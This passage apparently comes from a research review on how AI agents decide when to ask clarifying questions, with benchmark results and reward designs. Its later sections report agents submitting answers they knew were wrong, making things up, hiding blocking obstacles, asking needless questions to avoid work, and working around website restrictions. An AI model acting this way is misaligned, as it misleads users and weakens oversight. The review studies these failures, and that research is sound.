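| TheAgentCompany, input | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

On MCP-Atlas, clarifying the goal 10% of the way through a task nearly doubled the success rate, from 0.40 to 0.78, but by 70% it no longer helped. In one task, the user wanted a spreadsheet file but the instructions didn't name the format, and all three models chose a different one. When the clarification came halfway through, two of the three had to discard three to five actions. When it came at 90%, all three had already finished in the wrong format.

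Gulati and colleagues conclude that missing inputs can wait until about halfway. An agent that doesn't know which table holds the customer records can look through the database and may find it unaided, so less of its early work depends on the answer. They express the general idea as

value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − share of the work so far that depends on the answer)

Clarifying the goal in the first row was worth 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 at the start. If half of the work so far depends on that goal, clarifying it now can add at most 0.20.

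The results fit this idea less well than the conclusion suggests. On MCP-Atlas, supplying an input halfway raised success only from 0.33 to 0.36, a difference of about one case in 28. On SWE-Bench Pro, clarifying the goal still helped a great deal 90% of the way through, which contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. The striking result in the first row comes from 18 combinations of task and model, and MCP-Atlas tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so "10%" means the first or second action. The safest reading is that agents should settle the goal before they start work, and that how much they lose by asking later varies greatly from task to task.

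In a separate set of 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany, the agents could decide for themselves when to ask:

| Model | Sessions with a question | Average point of the first question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – |

The instructions partly prompted these questions by warning that the task might be missing critical information and telling the model to ask for it. That makes Gemini's lack of questions more surprising. Gulati and colleagues think the other two models asked too late for information about goals to help. But on this benchmark, the forced messages about goals made no difference, no matter when they were sent, so the sessions are not evidence that asking late did any harm. Newer models have since replaced all three.

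### Many agents, one person

Anyone who runs several agents at once may receive several questions at once, and answering one makes the others wait. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) prove in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* that if each agent rates how badly it needs an answer based only on its own task, no rating method can ensure that answering the highest rating first is always the best order.

In their model, each agent is missing one piece of information. It can search for this in existing records, ask the person, or get on with work that doesn't depend on it. The person is available some of the time and answers one question per period. Consider three agents that have nothing left to do except find their missing information:

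| Agent | Cost of each period's delay | Chance that a search finds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

If the person is always available and searches are cheap, the expected total costs are:

| Who gets the first answer | Only A and B | A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6.10 | 7.65 |
| B | 6.14 | 7.36 |

With two agents, the person should answer A while B searches, because delaying A does a lot of harm. B will probably need an answer in the next period, but making it wait does little harm. With three agents, answering A first would usually leave both B and C waiting. It is better to answer B while A searches, because A will probably find its own answer and leave the person free for C. A and B are the same in both cases, so a rating based on each agent's own uncertainty and urgency would rank them the same way both times and be wrong in one case.

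Finding the best order exactly becomes impractical as the number of agents grows. Wang and colleagues approximate it by working out the cost for each agent alone and for each pair:

price of sharing = cost of the pair with one person − cost of each agent with a person to itself

Suppose two agents can do nothing without an answer, each period of delay carries a penalty of 4 for one and 1 for the other, and the person is available half the time. The less urgent agent waits an extra two periods on average, so the pair adds a penalty of 2. The policy estimates the future penalty of each possible plan by adding the agents' separate penalties and the added penalties for all pairs, then picks the plan with the lowest total.

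Across 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks, this came within 0.07% of the lowest possible cost on average. The savings depended heavily on the alternative:

| Compared with | Average saving |
|---|---|
| Always asking, in random order | 30.6% |
| Searching once, then asking | 28.7% |
| Always asking, most urgent first | 18.2% |
| The same planning method without the prices for sharing | 1.1% |

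Most of the saving therefore comes from weighing searches against questions sensibly, and little from coordinating the agents. Coordination matters more in larger groups. In a further simulation, the saving over the method without prices rose from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48.

Wang and colleagues also had language models carry out purchasing tasks in groups of four. When the person was available only a quarter of the time and searches were expensive, including the prices saved 11.2% on average. That figure is imprecise because there were only ten groups and the standard deviation was 27 percentage points, but it is close to the model's prediction of 9.4%. When searches were expensive but the person was always available, including the prices made no difference.

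The theory also shows why the number of questions is a poor measure of how well an agent uses people's time. An agent that still has other work to do may be right to ask sooner, since it can keep working while it waits. In one example, under the best policy, adding one unit of such work raised the chance that the person would have to answer from 50% to 75%. Letting agents withdraw a question once they find the answer can also increase the number of answers people give while reducing the total cost.

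The calculations assume that every answer is correct and that the system has accurate estimates of how often searches succeed and how often the person is available. In tests with wrong estimates, the policy's cost stayed within 1% of the optimum on average but was up to 10% above it in individual cases. The model also leaves out the option of acting on a guess and repairing the result later, which the value-of-information rule often favours when mistakes do little harm.

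## How well models ask for help, and training them to ask

A rule for when to ask is useful only if the model detects that information is missing. Usage logs can't show which questions a model should have asked, so researchers take tasks that models can already do, remove some of the information, and give the model a way to ask for it.

### Blockers that appear during the work

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, built 300 such tasks. In half of them the model repairs real software, and in the other half it answers questions from a database. Each task contains three to five blockers, which are gaps, ambiguities or contradictions that the model can't resolve without asking. There are 1,131 blockers in total.

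| Type of blocker | Share | Example from a database task |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 42% | Count the "quick pit stops", with no definition of quick |
| Ambiguous request | 36% | Include countries "in the Middle East", a region people define differently |
| Contradiction | 22% | Report on northern California schools, but the schools named are in southern California |

Reviewers rejected any blocker that an agent could guess or look up, such as a setting with a common default. Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if models that couldn't ask passed it at most 5% of the time, and at least one model passed it close to 90% of the time when given all the answers.

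Most blockers become visible only after the agent starts working, so it can't pass the tasks by asking all its questions at the start. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of blockers when it could explore the database and 11% when it had only the task description.

A language model plays the person, using a list of the blockers and their answers. It gives the exact answer to a question about one of the blockers and replies "irrelevant question" to anything else, including very broad questions. A question about two blockers gets an answer to only one.

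The benchmark's score, Ask-F1, is the harmonic mean of question precision and blocker recall:

precision = relevant questions / all questions

recall = blockers resolved / all blockers

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an agent resolves four of five blockers by asking 50 questions, four of them relevant. Its recall is 80%, its precision is 8%, and its score is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or 14.5%. If it had asked only five questions, four of them relevant, it would have scored 80%. It would fail the task in both cases, because a correct solution requires all five answers.

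In the results below, a model passes a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds:

| Tasks and model | Passed with all the answers | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database, GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Database, GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Database, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
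| Database, Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Software, GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| Software, GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Software, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Software, Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

The pass rates make the models look worse at asking than they were. An agent with a 61% chance of resolving each of four blockers resolves all four only 14% of the time. If its attempts are independent, it has about a 36% chance of resolving all four at least once in three attempts, which is close to Claude's pass rate on database tasks.

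All four models passed far fewer software tasks than database tasks when they had to ask. Trinh and colleagues think models have learned so much about ordinary programming practice that they fill gaps with a confident best guess. Database tasks depend more on an organisation's own definitions, so a missing one is easier to notice.

### How the model families failed

The GPT models asked too few questions. GPT-5.3-Codex asked an average of one question per database task, although each task had about four blockers. The models also relied on false beliefs. In one task, GPT-5.4 had read that the working database had no column called "economic_resilience", but it still used that column to represent "stable economic conditions".

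Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per database task, many of them too broad, but only 2.7 per software task. Claude Opus 4.6 asked between four and five on both kinds. It explored much longer than the others, using up to five times as much text. It often noticed that it was stuck but didn't act on it.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that these patterns come from the models and not from particular tasks. But they ran every model in the same harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions and runs it as an agent. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up published in May, tested agents on HiL-Bench tasks in the harnesses that programmers use. The agents rarely used the built-in tools for asking questions, partly because some harnesses discourage questions once the agent has begun to write code.

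The team then added detailed instructions on when to ask and a new tool for asking questions. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, went from a 7% pass rate to 53%, but Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, went only from 3% to 15%. Codex responded most to the warning that it would fail if it didn't ask, while Claude Code responded more to a rule that even an answer implied by the existing code wasn't good enough.

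The jump in Codex's pass rate shows that a model's reluctance to ask can depend heavily on its instructions. However, Claude Code's rule would waste people's time in ordinary work, where the code often contains the answer. HiL-Bench can't measure this wasted time well because every task has several blockers, and its reviewers made sure that a model couldn't resolve them from the code.

Models have improved greatly since then. On the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* in early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 scored 79.7, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77.3 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3, compared with 38.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 9.7 for GPT-5.4. The leaderboard doesn't label these scores, but the older GPT models' scores match their pass rates, not their Ask-F1. Opus 4.6 passed only 24% of tasks in the original paper, so the test conditions may have changed, and the two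 sets of results aren't directly comparable.

The margins of error are four to five points, so the order of the top models is uncertain. Two-thirds of the tasks are public, so training on them or similar ones could explain part of the rise. But if the scores are pass rates, then on most tasks the best models now resolve every blocker in at least one of three attempts.

### Tests that include harmless gaps

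Many gaps in everyday requests don't matter, and a good assistant fills them in without asking. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed one or two details from tasks in the three benchmarks that the timing experiment used, making 285 variants. They ran agents on each variant to find out whether the gap mattered. Agents failed every attempt on 121 variants, had mixed results on 94, and reliably filled the gap themselves on the other 70.

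The table shows six of their results. As before, a model passes if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Benchmark and model | Attempts in which it asked | Passed with no way to ask | Passed when it could ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 74% |
| MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% | 78% |
| MCP-Atlas, Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% | 65% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 | 81% | 69% | 91% |
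| SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 79% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 73% | 72% |

Pu and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 asked too many questions. On MCP-Atlas, it asked about 1.7 per attempt, compared with about 0.8 for Claude Opus 4.5, but both gained almost the same amount from asking. On SWE-Bench Pro, however, GPT-5.2 gained 22 points from its questions, while the two models that seldom asked gained nothing. So whether it asks too many depends on the task and on how much interruptions burden the user.

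Models can adjust how often they ask when told how available the user is. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 attempts on MCP-Atlas when told that the user was waiting to answer, but 124 when told that the user was very busy and that it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. The gain in partial progress on the tasks fell from 25.6 points to 16.7, so the model kept about two-thirds of the benefit with less than half as many questions.

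Vague wording can do more harm than leaving a detail out. Agents often made a confident wrong guess when given a phrase such as "the file", whereas a detail that is missing entirely may be easier to notice.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) separately tests skills that these two tests combine. It gave agents incomplete descriptions of software faults and checked whether they noticed the gap, asked a targeted question and used the answer. Interaction improved results by up to 74% compared with no interaction.

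*From Questions to Decisions* (Zhou, 2026) tested whether agents can tell which missing facts matter. In 43 planning tasks, such as assigning nurses to shifts, some missing facts would change the best plan, while others with similar wording would not. Four leading models' questions uncovered only slightly more of the facts that mattered (39–52%) than of those that didn't (32–41%).

Asking good questions is also a different skill from interpreting the answers. Dai and colleagues had people play the assistant in a shopping task with five products, and the people identified the product the simulated user wanted 48% of the time. The best of 14 models did so 37% of the time, and the typical model about 25%. When the models read the people's conversations instead of their own, the typical model's accuracy rose to 49.5%, so the models could work out what the user wanted when someone else had asked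 good questions. This comparison is based on only 50 human sessions.

### Rewarding the question itself

Trinh and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to ask, using 120 HiL-Bench tasks of each kind in separate runs. Ask-F1 provides only one number at the end of a task, so they replaced it with a reward that judges each question as well:

reward = 0.3 × relevant questions − 0.1 × irrelevant or repeated questions + share of blockers found

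The agent that found four of five blockers with 50 questions would get 1.2 − 4.6 + 0.8 = −2.6. An agent that found the same four with five questions would get 1.2 − 0.1 + 0.8 = 1.9. An agent that asked no questions would get zero.

On 30 unseen tasks of each kind, the trained model asked more relevant questions, resolved more blockers and passed more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, though less than training on the same kind of task did. This suggests the model learned something general about noticing gaps. But both kinds of task used the same simulated person and the same categories of blocker, so it may partly have learned what scores as a good question on this benchmark. With 30 test tasks, one task changes the pass rate by more than three percentage points.

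HiL-Bench can reward questions automatically because it has a list of the blockers. *SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) instead based the reward on ratings from Claude Sonnet 4, which scored each question for relevance, clarity, specificity, how well it followed from the conversation, and whether it moved the task forward. The paper trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on synthetic conversations with ambiguous requests to book trains, hotels and restaurants. The model earned a further reward for putting its reasoning and question in the right format. Training used GRPO without the usual KL penalty.

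The table compares the result with the untrained model, a model trained to imitate successful conversations, and a model trained with DPO on pairs of conversations in which the assistant did or didn't ask.

| Method | Tasks completed | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with a prompt | 25.6% | 8.1 |
| Imitation | 28.8% | 7.3 |
| DPO | 45.7% | 5.9 |
| SpeakRL | 46.2% | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.1% | 6.3 |

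SpeakRL clearly beat the untrained model and imitation training, and its conversations were shorter. Its lead over DPO was well within the margin of error, so the experiment doesn't show that rating each question works better than comparing conversations with and without questions. The training and test conversations also came from the same collection, which made the test easier than one with unfamiliar requests would be.

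### Rewarding what the answer makes possible

A clarifying question can be clear, relevant and well phrased without affecting the result, so another way to judge it is by what happens after the person replies. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2025) took this approach. According to *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026), the method simulates several users who mean different things by the same ambiguous request, then trains the model to prefer the question whose answers best help it give each user what they meant.

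Suppose two simulated users make the analyst's request for sales by quarter, one meaning fiscal quarters and the other calendar quarters. Asking which quarters to use is better than asking whether they want a chart, because it lets the model give both users the right table. Their answers about the chart may help, but the model would still have to guess the quarters and would get one of the tables wrong.

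Pranav M R and colleagues extended this idea to several questions and a limited number of exchanges. Their training works as follows:

1. A model splits a detailed description of a photograph into separate details and hides between one and 15 of them.
2. It rewrites the rest as a natural request for an image.
3. The assistant, Qwen3-8B, questions a simulated user who has the full description but answers only what the assistant asks.
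4. The assistant writes its own description of the image the user wants.
5. Its reward is the share of hidden details that this description contains.

During training, the assistant could ask as many questions as there were hidden details. With that limit, it recovered 27.7% of the details before training and 78.2% afterwards. Training didn't help when the assistant couldn't ask anything (14.8% before and 13.6% after), so the gain came from better questions rather than better guesses.

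In other runs, the simulated user could lose patience. With a budget of B questions, the chance that the user stopped after at most b of them was

(b / B)^1.5

With a budget of 10, the user had a 35% chance of stopping within five questions. When tested on impatient users, a model trained on these impatient users recovered 65.9% of the details, less than the 69.1% recovered by the model trained on patient users, even though its training might have taught it to ask the most important questions first.

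The models learned what to ask better than when to stop asking. When they chose how many questions to ask, they asked too few and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less than when the number was fixed.

The training also worked with real people. In one study, 76 participants tried to recreate 77 photographs by describing them and answering the assistant's questions. The image's similarity to the photograph, as measured by computer, increased about twice as much with the trained assistant as with the untrained one. People answered 2.8 questions per image instead of 4.9 and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534. But the trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer, so the conversations contained more words in total. The assistant kept asking until the person stopped it or it reached 15 questions, so the study didn't test whether it could stop at the right time.

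### People who don't have the answer ready

Most of this training and testing uses a simulated user who knows the answer and gives it when asked. Zhou compared such a user with 19 human participants over 79 sessions. After the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of the humans' replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of an ordinary simulated user's replies.

If an agent needs four such facts, and each arrives in a single reply at these rates, it gets all four about 75% of the time with the simulated user and about 11% of the time with the human participants. People may give more complete answers to a direct question than when reacting to a faulty plan, so the real gap could be smaller. Even so, an agent trained on complete answers has little incentive to learn to follow up on incomplete ones. Zhou used the human sessions to build a simulated user that withholds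 facts more realistically.

A simulated person can also be too strict. The model that answers questions in HiL-Bench wrongly rejected about 9% of valid ones in a check against human labels. At that rate, an agent that asks one good question about each of four blockers would get all four answers about 69% of the time, unless it rephrases the rejected questions.

Some simulated users produce results close to those from real people. In a test by Dai and colleagues, three models identified the intended product 42% of the time with a simulated user and 41% of the time with people. But those people were describing purchases they had already made, so they knew what they wanted. The test provides little evidence about how models perform with people who are still deciding.

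### Asking instead of working

A reward for good questions can teach a model to ask when it should be working, as when Cursor's Composer put off risky edits by asking needless clarifying questions. The HiL-Bench reward doesn't depend on finishing the task, so an agent that asks five perfect questions and writes no code earns 0.3 × 5 + 1 = 2.5, the same as one that also completes the repair. The trained model did pass more tasks, but every task required several questions, so the experiment couldn't show whether the model would also ask when it already had everything it needed.

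SpeakRL carries a similar risk. Its format reward gives full marks only when the model asks a question, and Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that nothing penalises unnecessary questions. The shorter conversations in their tests suggest that the missing penalty did no harm there.

A safer reward adds points for finishing the task and subtracts some for each question. Suppose success adds 1 and a question subtracts 0.05. If one answer would raise the agent's chance of success from 30% to 80%, asking increases its average reward from 0.30 to 0.75. If the task is simply hard, and the chance is 20% with or without an answer, asking reduces the average reward from 0.20 to 0.15. An agent that asks once and then gives up gets −0.05.

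Dai and colleagues used a similar reward to train a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. The reward was higher when the model ranked the intended product highly at the end of the conversation, and it fell with each turn. After training, the model chose the right product 23.6% of the time, up from 15.2%, and its conversations were one turn shorter on average. It was confidently wrong in 19% of conversations, down from 53%. That drop may matter more than the modest gain in accuracy, because a model has to recognise its own uncertainty before it can ask about it.

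### Obstacles that go unreported

An agent can also recognise a problem and not report it. The HiL-Bench failures included 20 database attempts in which Claude Opus 4.6, with no way to ask questions, pursued the wrong goal, made something up or knowingly submitted bad work. In nine of them, it submitted an answer despite clear evidence that the answer was wrong. Being able to ask hardly helped, as it did the same in eight out of 20 with the question tool. On software tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes resubmitted faulty work several times, even after a prompt to reconsider it.

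Newer models still have this problem. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI found that in two of its tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Instructions added to Codex substantially reduce these omissions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) examined cases where Claude took unintended actions on real websites. In most, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

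Neither Ask-F1 nor a pass rate measures whether a model that guesses tells the user it is guessing. If a model gives the analyst a table in calendar quarters and notes that it wasn't sure which kind of quarter she meant, she can correct it in one reply. HiL-Bench would mark that table wrong with or without the note. To measure whether models disclose such problems, researchers could include an obstacle in a task that nobody can remove, such as a file that no longer exists, and check whether the agent's final message mentions the obstacle.

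Training could also reward agents for reporting failure honestly. Suppose a finished task gets a reward of 1, a failed one gets 0, and the checker catches 80% of false claims of success. A false claim then gets 0.2 on average, while an honest report of failure gets 0. A reward of 0.3 for an accurate report of failure would make honesty the better choice. The agent would still do better to try the task first, because it might succeed and could report the obstacle if it didn't.
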